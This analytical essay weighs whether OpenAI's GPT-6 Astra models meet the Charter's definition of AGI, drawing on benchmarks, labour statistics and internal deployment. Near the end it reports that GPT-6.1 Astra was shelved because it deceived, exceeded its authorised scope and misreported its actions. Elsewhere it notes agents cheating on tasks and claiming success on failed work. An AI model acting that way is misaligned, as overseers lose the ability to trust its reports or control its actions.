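The scale also misses some kinds of progress. Its mathematics tests run from arithmetic to calculus, so a model that proves new theorems gets the same ten points as one that solves calculus problems. Hendrycks and colleagues designed the scale this way because they wanted to describe a well-educated person. They call their standard "human-level AI, not economy-level AI" and do not offer it as a forecast of automation.

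Adding up the points also means, as they acknowledge, that a system could score 90% with no long-term memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain, so a severe weakness should drag down the whole score. The ordinary average of GPT-5's ten results is 57%, but their geometric mean (the tenth root of their product) is zero because one of them is zero. Neither figure is a sensible summary by itself, since the first hides the missing memory and the second hides GPT-5's results in the other domains.

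Aguilera Briones praises this definition for its precise comparison group. But he points out that it leaves open whether a system may rely on a person's prompts, which is a large part of what "highly autonomous" means in the Charter.

### Learning new skills

A system could do well on all these tests because its developers trained it on similar material. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, tries to avoid this by defining AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) traces the idea to a 2019 paper that treated intelligence as efficiency in learning skills. On this view, a program that needs a million games to reach a certain level at chess is less intelligent than a person who reaches the same level in a hundred.

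The foundation's first benchmark, by François Chollet, consisted of puzzles with coloured grids. The test-taker had to work out a rule from a few examples, which took people about 30 seconds. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, uses small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the goal as well as the rules.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two main scores for Astra: 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when OpenAI's own software preserved its hidden reasoning between steps. With that software, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The human figures came from about 500 members of the public, and each level's median covers only the people who finished it.

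So by this measure Astra learned at least as efficiently as people did. But the 99.9% run cost about $19,000, enough to pay people for more than a thousand attempts at a game at ARC Prize's rates. The definition doesn't specify which kind of efficiency counts.

ARC Prize refused to call Astra AGI because of the limits of its test. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, and the foundation had warned from the start that a top score would not prove a system was AGI. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, agreed that the result was impressive but expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. The benchmark is best understood as a test that an AGI should be able to pass, but that other systems might pass too.

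### OpenAI's own scale and research goals

OpenAI's five-level scale, which Bloomberg reported in July 2024, ranks systems by the kind of thing they do:

1. Chatbots hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners solve problems at a human level.
3. Agents take actions on a user's behalf.
4. Innovators help to invent things.
5. Organisations do the work of an entire organisation.

None of OpenAI's levels is labelled AGI. Fortune (2024) asked where superintelligence would fit, and noted that DeepMind's scale has no equivalent to doing the work of an organisation. DeepMind's levels describe how well a system performs, while OpenAI's describe a sequence of activities that a system need not master in order. A model might contribute to a mathematical discovery and still be unreliable at booking a flight. The ability to invent, which Altman called "AGI-like" in Astra, would belong at OpenAI's level 4.

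"Five Levels of General AI Capabilities", the unpublished paper behind the internal argument that Wired reported in June 2025, was about a scale of this sort. According to Wired, it described a range of increasing capability and did not settle on one definition of AGI. Outsiders could have held the company to a published scale, whether or not it used the term "AGI".

In October 2025, Altman announced the goals of building an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. These goals are easier to check than a promise of AGI because each specifies a job and a date, though OpenAI would still have to explain what an intern must be able to do. A human intern usually works on part of a project that someone else chose, while a researcher also decides which projects are worth doing and notices when one has gone wrong. Neither goal is a definition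 of AGI, since AI research is a tiny part of all economically valuable work.

### AGI and superintelligence

Superintelligence is a higher standard than any of these. Morris and colleagues reserve the term for level 5, where a system outperforms every human at a wide range of tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, an AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Both definitions require breadth. Morris and colleagues class DeepMind's AlphaFold as narrow because it only predicts the shapes of proteins, though it does so better than the best scientists.

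The Charter definition falls between human-level AI and superintelligence. A system has to outperform people at most work, but it could still be worse than them at a large minority of jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, Replacement AI, for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people, making human labour economically obsolete. That is closer to what many people fear when they hear the word AGI, and it is a much higher bar than the Charter's.

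### One agent, several verdicts

A hypothetical software agent does research-level mathematics and outperforms nine out of ten office workers at their own jobs. It works for days without help and can learn a new office task from a manual. But it has no robot body, and it retains no memories after a job ends.

| Standard | Verdict | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Charter, counting only jobs that people can do from home as desk work | Fails in the US | Those jobs earn less than half of wages |
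| Charter, loosest reading with the broadest count of desk work | Passes | Desk work then earns well over half of wages |
| DeepMind's level 3, Expert | Passes, if it is as good at most other mental tasks | Physical tasks do not count |
| DeepMind's ten faculties | Unclear | Motor control is part of one faculty, and there is no pass mark |
| Well-educated adult | Fails, with at most 90% | It stores no long-term memories |
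| Any skill a human can learn | Fails on a plain reading | Many human skills are physical |
| Coffee test | Fails | It cannot enter a kitchen |

The coffee test requires a machine to go into a stranger's home and make coffee. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* says people often attribute the test to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. A lasting memory would remove the agent's obstacle under the well-educated-adult standard but would not help it pass the coffee test. A robot body would remove its obstacle to the coffee test but would not help it meet the well-educated-adult standard. People who agree about what the agent can do could therefore still reach different conclusions about whether it is AGI, depending on which standard they use.

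Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* declared Astra to be AGI under a definition the consultancy had published in August 2025. That definition requires software to learn skills, collaborate and build tools in pursuit of goals across domains. Yet the first of Forrester's four stages, the one Astra reached, requires only effective work within a specific domain under close supervision. That does not seem general, and a system that needs close supervision is not highly autonomous in the Charter's sense. Forrester is right that some critics' requirements for AGI have drifted towards superintelligence, but its own requirements are, if anything, too low.

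### Whether AGI is a milestone at all

One response is to stop looking for the right definition. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil in 2025, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that no definition identifies a moment when AI's properties or effects suddenly change. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which unmistakably worked and immediately changed the world. They expect AGI's arrival to be neither unmistakable nor immediately world-changing, so a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to act differently.

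Their main reason is that an invention changes the economy only as people adopt it. Firms have to develop products, retrain staff and reorganise work, which took decades with electricity and computing. Their argument about danger is similar. A system may be capable of doing something, but its power to do it depends on what its surroundings allow, and people can withhold that power.

Kapoor and Narayanan also think each family of definitions fails. Some definitions concern a system's inner workings, which are hard to observe. Others rely on benchmarks, which encourage developers to chase scores. They put the Charter definition in a third family, based on impact. They say it would be very useful if anyone could apply it, but whether AI outperforms people at their jobs is a fact about the world, not the system. For instance, an AI can't do a medical researcher's job if society refuses to let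 it run experiments on people. They therefore call testing for AGI in a laboratory a "category error".

This last argument goes too far. A surgeon who loses her licence doesn't become a worse surgeon, and employers judge applicants before hiring them. Morris and colleagues' distinction between potential and deployment answers most of the medical example. A practical difficulty remains, because a laboratory may be unable to imitate a messy job well enough for anyone to trust the result. The claim that a declaration would have no consequences was also too strong in 2025, when OpenAI's contract with Microsoft still gave such a declaration legal force, but it is much closer to the truth now.

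Kapoor and Narayanan still emphasise slow adoption, but in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they and Rishi Bommasani describe AI as a transformative technology. They maintain that human and organisational change will set the pace. The essay announces a new research organisation, and the three want better evidence on questions including whether AI will improve itself.

The best reply to them is based on that prospect. Most of the delays they describe come from persuading other people to use a technology. An AI company that automates its own research doesn't have to persuade anyone, because it uses the technology itself to build better AI. The effects could begin while the system is still internal, before any outside firm has reorganised.

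Full automation could matter much more than partial automation because any work left to people limits how fast development can go. Suppose AI does half of the work of developing a new model instantly, and people take as long as before to do the rest. Development becomes at most twice as fast. If AI does 90% of the work, the limit is ten times as fast, and at 99% it is a hundred times. The gains are modest at first and rise steeply as the last human tasks are automated. An automated intern and an automated researcher could therefore have very different effects, even if the difference in ability between them looked small.

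But Kapoor and Narayanan point to other limits on the speed of AI research besides people: the cost of computing, data that can come only from the real world, and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas. If experiments that can't be shortened take up 30% of the time, development can go at most about 3.3 times as fast, however good the AI researchers are. Even so, if a company made a year's progress in less than four months, its competitors and regulators would have to respond with some urgency.

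Kapoor and Narayanan accept that they may be wrong about self-improvement, and they favour systems that would give early warning of it. They rightly add that AGI definitions don't cover self-improvement. Hendrycks and colleagues list it separately as Recursive AI, a system that can do all AI research and development without human input, and say it could arrive before or after AGI. A system might automate AI research but fail the Charter's test because it could do little else, while one that outperforms people at most jobs might be bad at designing its successor.

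## How close current systems come to the definition

Nobody appears to have run the experiment that the Charter definition seems to require, in which one system and a sample of workers do a representative selection of the economy's work and judges compare the results. The available evidence consists of benchmarks that each cover part of the definition, plus national statistics on jobs and output. The most relevant OpenAI models are GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. Some of the most useful studies tested only older models, and scores have been rising so fast that the results may not hold for newer ones.

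### Paid work, judged against a professional's

OpenAI's GDPval comes closest to the Charter's wording because it compares models' work with that of experienced professionals. Other experts judge the two pieces of work without knowing which one came from the model. The longest tasks span several weeks of work, according to Patwardhan and colleagues. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported that by early 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached parity with the professionals and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better.

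Astra is several releases newer than GPT-5.2, so it very likely beats those experts more often than it loses to them. But its launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gives no GDPval score. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), published when Astra's predecessor launched in July, reported only a variant called GDPval-AA, which uses Elo ratings. As in chess, the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side wins. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,748 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,494, so on the usual formula Sol would win about 81% of comparisons between them. That is a large improvement, but it doesn't measure how often Sol would beat a person.

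GDPval also leaves out much of what a job involves. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed it and two similar benchmarks in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, and they expect progress on all three to go along with real usefulness. But the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score would not mean that a model could do a digital profession from end to end.

Current systems look much less capable on the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 projects in 23 fields. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of work, or about 25 hours each. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same brief. The main measure, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the AI's work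 is at least as good.

When the index came out, the best agent scored 2.5%. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The agents had up to 24 hours per project and access to more than 30 professional applications, and a separate critic agent reviewed their drafts.

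Some of the failures would be hard to spot without opening the files. One brief asked for photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed. An automated judge the researchers had calibrated on older models accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human judges did. So any claim about AGI that depends on AI systems grading other AI systems deserves some suspicion.

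The Decoder gives the projects' combined value as $144,000, or $600 each. The researchers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project. If it had always spent the full amount, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, because most attempts failed. The true figure is lower because many attempts stopped short of the limit, but it excludes the cost of checking which results were acceptable.

The index shows that a model can match professionals on GDPval's written briefs and still fail most commissions that a client would pay for. It is a poor estimate of how much desk work AI can do, because its fields lean towards design, animation and audio, which make up a small part of the wage bill, and because newer models have since overtaken the July-era and older ones in that comparison.

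Fortune (2026) reported on an MIT study that measured how often AI met a "minimally sufficient" standard on text-based tasks, a lower bar than the Charter's "outperform". The researchers estimated that success rates were rising by up to 11 percentage points a year, and that by 2029 most models would meet the standard on 80% to 95% of such tasks. They thought widespread automation might still be some way off where mistakes have serious consequences. The study came out in April, before Astra, and its timetable may already be too slow. Even if models kept to that timetable, their work would only be adequate, which falls short of the Charter's definition.

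### Finishing the whole task

OpenAI promoted its recent models with a different benchmark, *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), which consists of long professional tasks in 55 sub-industries. More than 300 industry experts supplied and checked the tasks. OpenAI's launch page lists a score of 59.3% for Astra, which news reports repeated.

Astra's 59.3% is an average that includes credit for partly finished tasks, so it doesn't mean that Astra can do 59.3% of professional work. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, Astra fully passed 34.2% of tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 led with an average of 63.2% and a full-pass rate of 38.2%. In July, *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), from Berkeley RDI, the research centre that co-leads the benchmark, reported an average of 53.6% and a full-pass rate of 30.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

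Other benchmarks that require a complete result also give Astra well under half.

| Type of work | GPT-6 Astra's pass rate | A rival model's |
|---|---|---|
| Business workflows across several apps (AutomationBench) | 41.4% | 31.4% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Long professional tasks (Agents' Last Exam) | 34.2% | 38.2% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Financial models in spreadsheets (MBABench 2.0) | 15.8% | 7.9% (Claude Fable 5.1) |

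An accountant who receives a half-finished spreadsheet may save time by completing it, so the average score, which includes partial credit, gives some indication of how useful AI is as an assistant. The full-pass rate is more informative for a system that is supposed to work by itself.

These three benchmarks check whether a model's work meets set criteria rather than comparing it with a person's work, and a busy professional might also fail some of those criteria. Astra's 34% pass rate therefore doesn't prove that it is worse than people at the tasks it failed, but it does make it hard to argue that Astra could take over most of the tasks unsupervised.

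The scores also depend on the software around the model. Astra got its 15.8% on financial models when running in Codex, OpenAI's tool for programmers, but got 7.9% in ChatGPT. OpenAI reported scores for Claude Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam of 40.5% in July and 48.7% in September. Anyone who declares a "system" to be AGI would have to specify which software it includes.

Speed and price are more favourable to AI. Astra's run on Agents' Last Exam cost about $1,100, or less than $10 a task, and took roughly an hour per task. If failed attempts were easy to detect, a firm could retry a task many times before hiring a professional became cheaper.

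The best result for GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer model, is on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from the research firm SemiAnalysis. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked it first overall but found it bad at software engineering. They chose fields where they expect the most advanced AI to matter most, such as chip design, biology and trading, and they criticise GDPval and Agents' Last Exam for choosing fields by their place in the economy. Their choice works well for tracking the most capable models, but it is the wrong sample for judging whether a model meets the Charter's definition, because "most economically valuable work" includes plenty of work that will never need the best model.

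### Open-ended work at a real employer

Epoch AI has gone furthest towards testing whether models could hold actual jobs. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's regular work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Staff marked the results by hand against the standards they apply to each other.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, each meeting 65% of the items on the marking scheme. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) still counts a score of 65% as a failed task. Epoch would have rejected all of this work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

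The mistakes were often errors of judgment. When Astra had to run a small pilot experiment on other AI models, it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A competent researcher might also set the limit too low, but would probably notice the mistake on seeing so many blank answers. Models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis.

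*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with six newer models, including the two at the top of Epoch's overall index of AI ability. None met the standard for an employee.

Epoch is one small research organisation, and its work is harder to specify than that of many offices. Its test is also a little biased against AI. The staff removed a simple chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch has partly automated that step in its own work. If a test drops tasks as AI masters them, the average score will stay low even as AI takes over more of the job. Still, in February AI failed every one of his own tasks that Epoch's Anson Ho gave it. Reaching two-thirds of a marking scheme by October is quick progress, even allowing for the different tasks.

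### Working without supervision

The best-known measure of autonomy is the time horizon, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Researchers record how long skilled people take to complete a range of tasks, mostly in software, then find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In November 2026 METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers. That figure is the time a skilled person would need, and the model itself may take much more or less.

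"Half the time" is easy to overlook. Suppose that a model is equally likely to go wrong in each hour's worth of work. If it completes 50% of 27-hour tasks, it will complete a task of length *t* hours with probability

0.5^(*t*/27)

A model with a 27-hour time horizon on METR's measure succeeds on about half of tasks of that length. If its chance of failing were the same in each hour of a task, it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine hours and 99% of the time on tasks of about 24 minutes. METR's data may not follow this simple curve, and a model that notices its mistakes could do better. But a manager who wants an assistant to be right 99 times in 100 can't give it a 27-hour project just because it has a 27-hour horizon.

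The measure also doesn't transfer to all desk work. The Center for AI Safety tried to apply it to the Remote Labor Index, using records of how long each project had taken a professional, but the models' success rate did not fall as projects got longer. The models failed at some tasks that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music or trying out a real-time game, but took minutes to finish digital art or coding that takes a professional hours. These gaps can close abruptly. On a related skill, reading printed string quartets into musical notation, OpenAI reports a score of 0.84 for Astra, against 0.19 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

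Agents can work for a long time when a computer can check the result. In March 2026 Nvidia described an agent that spent seven days rewriting low-level code for its processors without human intervention. According to 新智元's *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026), it explored more than 500 approaches and produced 40 working versions, the best of them up to 3.5% faster than Nvidia's own. The agent could measure the speed of each version itself, but there is no similar automatic test for a legal settlement.

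新智元 also reports that Astra can take an idea for an experiment, write and run the code inside OpenAI's codebase, and return the results. Given a research paper, it reportedly does about a week of a top researcher's work. That would satisfy the loose sense of "highly autonomous".

There is less evidence for strict autonomy, in which the system also works out what needs doing. At the launch, the OpenAI researcher Mia Glaese said she expected people to delegate much more complex work while still "directing the work at a much higher level" (quoted by Franzen). Astra waits for a person's input on consequential decisions, which OpenAI presents as a strength. This may be a design choice, so it doesn't prove that Astra couldn't decide for itself. The failed experiment at Epoch is better evidence of a limit, because nothing in the product's design required Astra to misread its own results.

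### Guessing and cheating

How much checking a system needs depends partly on whether it admits failure. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, asks models about 6,000 expert-level questions in fields such as law, health and engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is based on the questions a model fails to answer correctly. It is the percentage of those questions to which the model gives a wrong answer, rather than giving a partly right one or admitting that it doesn't know. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at its highest effort setting.

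The 59% is a share of the questions the model didn't answer correctly, not of all its answers. If a model answers 60 questions out of 100 correctly, a rate of 59% means that it answers about 24 of the other 40 wrongly and handles the remaining 16 more cautiously. GPT-5.5 had a rate of about 86% earlier in the year, so OpenAI's models have improved. But a professional who bluffed on most of the questions they couldn't answer would need close supervision, however many they got right.

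Agents can also be wrong about their own work. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* cites an analysis of older models on its business workflows, in which GPT-5.4 reported success in 84% of its failures and Gemini did so in 91%. OpenAI says Astra is about three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misstate its abilities, which is a related but different problem.

OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, looks strongest in how rarely it cheats. Gray Swan, a security company, puts agents through 25 scenarios and records how often they cheat on the task. In early December, Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of any model on the company's tracker, while the worst model cheated in more than 60%. A low rate makes an agent safer to leave alone, but it can still make honest mistakes, and Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly.

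### "Most" work, including the physical kind

Every benchmark described so far tests work done on a computer. Snorkel AI states that Agents' Last Exam covers only non-physical industries, and the Remote Labor Index consists of remote work by design. OpenAI's launch tables for Astra cover nine areas, from coding to long documents, and none involves moving an object.

Robots have outperformed people at some physical work for decades. A welding robot in a car factory is faster and more consistent than a human welder, but engineers set it up for one set of movements on one production line. For a robot to count towards the Charter definition as part of a general system, the system would have to be able to use it for unfamiliar work in places not arranged for it, such as a patient's bedroom or a half-built house. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that Astra can do this.

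This gap matters more than any score on office tasks for judging whether AI can outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". On Dingel and Neiman's figures, jobs that can be done remotely account for less than half of American wages, so even a system that did all of them perfectly would not cover most work by that measure.

National statistics provide a check that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of tasks. If AI were replacing people across the economy, employers would produce as much as before with far fewer hours of human work. In the extreme case where AI took over half of all hours and output stayed the same, output per hour would double. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the past two years.

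Job losses attributed to AI are visible but still small compared with the labour market. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites figures from the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas showing that companies attributed more than 100,000 American job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026. That is less than 0.1% of the roughly 160 million jobs in the United States. The count could be too high, because blaming AI may sound better to investors than admitting to weak sales, or too low, because it misses employers who don't mention AI and those who stop hiring instead of cutting jobs.

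Neither statistic shows anything like broad substitution. That doesn't settle what AI is able to do, because there are several reasons why its use would trail behind its ability:

- Savings are modest until nobody has to check the work. Suppose that a report takes an analyst ten hours, and that AI can draft it in minutes but the analyst then needs six hours to find and fix the errors. The firm saves four hours and still needs the analyst. Once the drafts are reliable enough to use unread, the remaining six hours disappear at once.
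- Firms need time to adopt a new model. Astra had been on sale for only three months by December, and for corporate customers OpenAI left it switched off at launch until an administrator enabled it.
- The best model may be too expensive for the job. Kan and colleagues think many tasks already can't justify the price of Claude Fable 5.2.

Hong and colleagues use the threshold effect in the first of these to explain why AI can do so well on benchmarks while its economic impact lags. The effect also means the statistics could change quickly. Output per hour would show little change during a long period in which AI produces mostly usable drafts, but that period could end within a few model releases. Weak statistics are therefore good evidence that broad substitution hasn't happened, but much weaker evidence that it is far away.

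### The claim that AGI has already arrived

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expressed a similar view before Brockman said in September that he personally thought OpenAI was "there". On Nvidia's earnings call on 26 August, Huang said that AGI could be considered achieved for many tasks. 新智元 reports that he had been asked about the race to AGI and saw little left to argue about, since the industry hadn't agreed on what intelligence is. He imagined Nvidia employing about 40,000 people alongside 400,000 digital workers, or even 4 million.

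Huang could point to Nvidia's agent, which had just scored 100% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3. The agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scored only about 30% without Nvidia's software. François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, objected within hours that the public games are only a demonstration set, and compared the result to finishing a video game's tutorial. Astra's scores on the benchmark are much better evidence because ARC Prize measured them on unpublished games.

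A good deal of evidence supports Huang's and Brockman's position. Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics. It also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 186 of each other; the best human result was 240. In work on OpenAI's first chip, it reportedly wrote key pieces of code that ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as experts' versions. In these areas Astra more than meets the definition's requirement to "outperform humans", even when compared with some of the best in the world.

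Huang says "for many tasks", but the Charter says "most" economically valuable work, and a system could be the best in the world at a thousand tasks without coming near half of the economy's work. Huang also applies the term AGI task by task, while the Charter uses it for a kind of system. AGI is supposed to be general, so it makes little sense to say that it has arrived for some tasks and not for others.

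Critics point out that AI's most impressive results cluster in tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as whether a proof is valid or a program runs faster. Developers can then reward a model for millions of correct attempts in training, and the model can test its own work as it goes. Both are much harder when success depends on whether a client likes an animation or a research plan turns out to be worth following. The results at Epoch and on the Remote Labor Index fit this explanation well. The pattern is uneven even within computing. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra set a record on Epoch's mathematics index but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on its software index.

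The more careful optimists make a narrower claim. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, who writes widely on using AI at work, defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer. He judges Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" there, and finds that the remaining gaps are no longer simple errors and have become harder to describe. He acknowledges that his definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

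OpenAI's own leaders haven't agreed on how close the company is either. According to 新智元, Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, considered OpenAI still 20% short of AGI in August. This may be the source of TMTPost's report that unnamed executives said it had covered 80% of the distance.

### The strictest and loosest readings, tested

Current systems fall far short of the definition on its strictest coherent reading. GPT-6.2 Astra can't do the physical work that this reading includes, and it doesn't yet meet the standard of an ordinary employee in one research office, let alone that of the leading people in each occupation. More office skills alone would not be enough, because physical occupations make up too much of the world's work.

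The loosest reading requires only that judges usually prefer the system's work to an ordinary worker's, on tasks that a person defines and checks. GDPval fits these conditions well, though it compares systems with experienced professionals, who are harder to beat than ordinary workers. If GPT-5.2 matched those professionals, Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra probably beat ordinary workers on most tasks of this kind.

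It is unclear whether tasks of that kind make up enough of the economy. Workers in GDPval's 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion, between a quarter and a third of American wages, so a system that outperformed people on all of their work would still fall short of half. It would have to do similarly well across a much wider range of desk work. On the broadest count in Bouquet and Sheffi's figures, such work accounts for 66% of wages, and a system would need to outperform people on about 76% of it to reach half (0.76 × 66% ≈ 50%). On Dingel and Neiman's narrower count, it accounts for less than half of wages, so outperforming people on all of it would not be enough.

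With the right tools, GPT-6.2 Astra quite possibly already meets the loosest reading of the definition on the broad count. Nobody has shown that it does, and the Remote Labor Index gives reason not to assume that success on clearly specified tasks extends to all desk work. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty fairly cheaply by repeating GDPval's blind comparisons with its newest model, in many more occupations and with the vague instructions employees actually get.

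## What it means for an AGI to be internal

Outside testers can study GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI sells it. The system in Altman's forecast would be internal, so he could call it AGI before OpenAI had made it cheap enough to sell or let anyone outside the company try it. "Internal" could mean anything from a model that three researchers are experimenting with to one that the whole company relies on every day.

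### The stages between training and release

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the evaluation group Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) adds that the system must already be doing useful work, which separates deployment from development. A model can therefore exist inside OpenAI for some time before OpenAI deploys it, even internally.

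| Stage | Who can use the model | Does it fit Altman's "internal system"? |
|---|---|---|
| In training | The people training and testing it | Only if a snapshot is already good enough |
| Research only | A small team, for experiments | Yes |
| Wide staff use | Much of the company, for daily work | Yes, most naturally |
| Selected partners | Outside organisations the company chooses | Loosely |
| General sale | Any paying customer | No, though it was internal earlier |

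The stages can overlap. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. Anthropic has said that its employees used the model widely while still developing it. Six weeks after staff got the early version, the company announced the model and gave it to a small set of cybersecurity partners, with no plan to sell it generally.

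Altman's forecast best fits a model that OpenAI's researchers or wider staff are using. It could also cover a model that partners have seen, since OpenAI demonstrated Astra to customers in August while it was still unreleased. The forecast would probably come true even if OpenAI released a model in December that Altman was willing to call AGI, because every model on sale was internal first.

The system might be an enhanced version of a model that customers already have. Delaney and colleagues count staff use of a public model as internal if the model has extra capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) goes further and includes any model that does "privileged tasks" inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if it is also on general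 sale. Under these definitions, OpenAI could take a released model, connect it to the company's own code, run hundreds of copies together and call the result an internal AGI. That would stretch the ordinary meaning of "internal", but it would fit the Charter's word "systems".

### How far ahead internal models are

OpenAI demonstrated what its unreleased models can do in December 2026, when it published a computer-checked disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. Six papers dated 4 December accompany the proof. *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* (杨, 2026) reports that the result came from an internal model.

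Topologists count two shapes as the same if you can stretch or bend one into the other without tearing or gluing. A stricter test also requires the change to be smooth. The conjecture was that any smooth four-dimensional shape that passes the first test for being a sphere also passes the second. OpenAI's model constructed a shape that passes only the first.

The papers run to about 465 pages and present two approaches to the problem. Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, accepted the proof that one such shape exists, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026). The model built on existing research. According to Morrison's *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026), one of the two approaches, which Lean has not checked, follows a research programme that Morrison helped develop and uses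 mathematical objects that Morrison defined with two colleagues.

The checked proof shows that an unreleased model can settle a question that topologists had long been unable to answer. It doesn't show how large the gap is between internal and public models, because nobody has published a comparison in which a public model got the same problem and the same computing power. A proof in topology is also weak evidence of whether a model can do most economically valuable work.

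GPT-6.1 Astra is a different sort of evidence because OpenAI had meant to sell it. The model was due in October 2026. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), people expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially in handling tasks without human help. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that it showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked of it without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on a test of staying within its authorised scope and a test of reporting what it had done.

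The Charter definition doesn't require a system to be honest or safe, so these failures would not automatically disqualify GPT-6.1 Astra. They do bear on whether it was "highly autonomous". The fairer test of autonomy is how much checking a system needs compared with a competent person. A model that exceeds its instructions and then hides it needs more checking, as an employee who did the same would, so it can be less autonomous by this test even if it acts more independently.

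The usual gap between internal use and release seems to be weeks or months. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before launching it. Delaney and colleagues think the gap has since shrunk. They cite three weeks of outside testing for GPT-5, but acknowledge that internal testing may have started earlier. A short gap can still matter when models improve quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, planned GPT-6.1 for October and released GPT-6.2 in November, so a two-month lead could put its staff a model or two ahead of everyone else.

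### Can a system outperform people at work it has never done?

An internal system should count as AGI if there is good evidence that it is able to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Read literally, the Charter requires systems that *do* outperform humans at most of this work, which an internal system could never do because the work done inside OpenAI is a tiny part of the economy. That reading is too strict, for the reasons that led Morris and colleagues to separate ability from deployment.

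That evidence needn't cover most of the work in the economy. Suppose OpenAI drew 400 tasks at random from all paid work, with each task's chance of selection proportional to the wages paid for it. If judges preferred the system's results on 60% of them, the usual margin of error would be about five percentage points, so the true share would very likely be more than half. OpenAI could run this test without releasing the model by paying outside professionals to take part in confidence. Physical tasks would be harder to test, because someone would have to let an unreleased system control a robot in a kitchen or a hospital.

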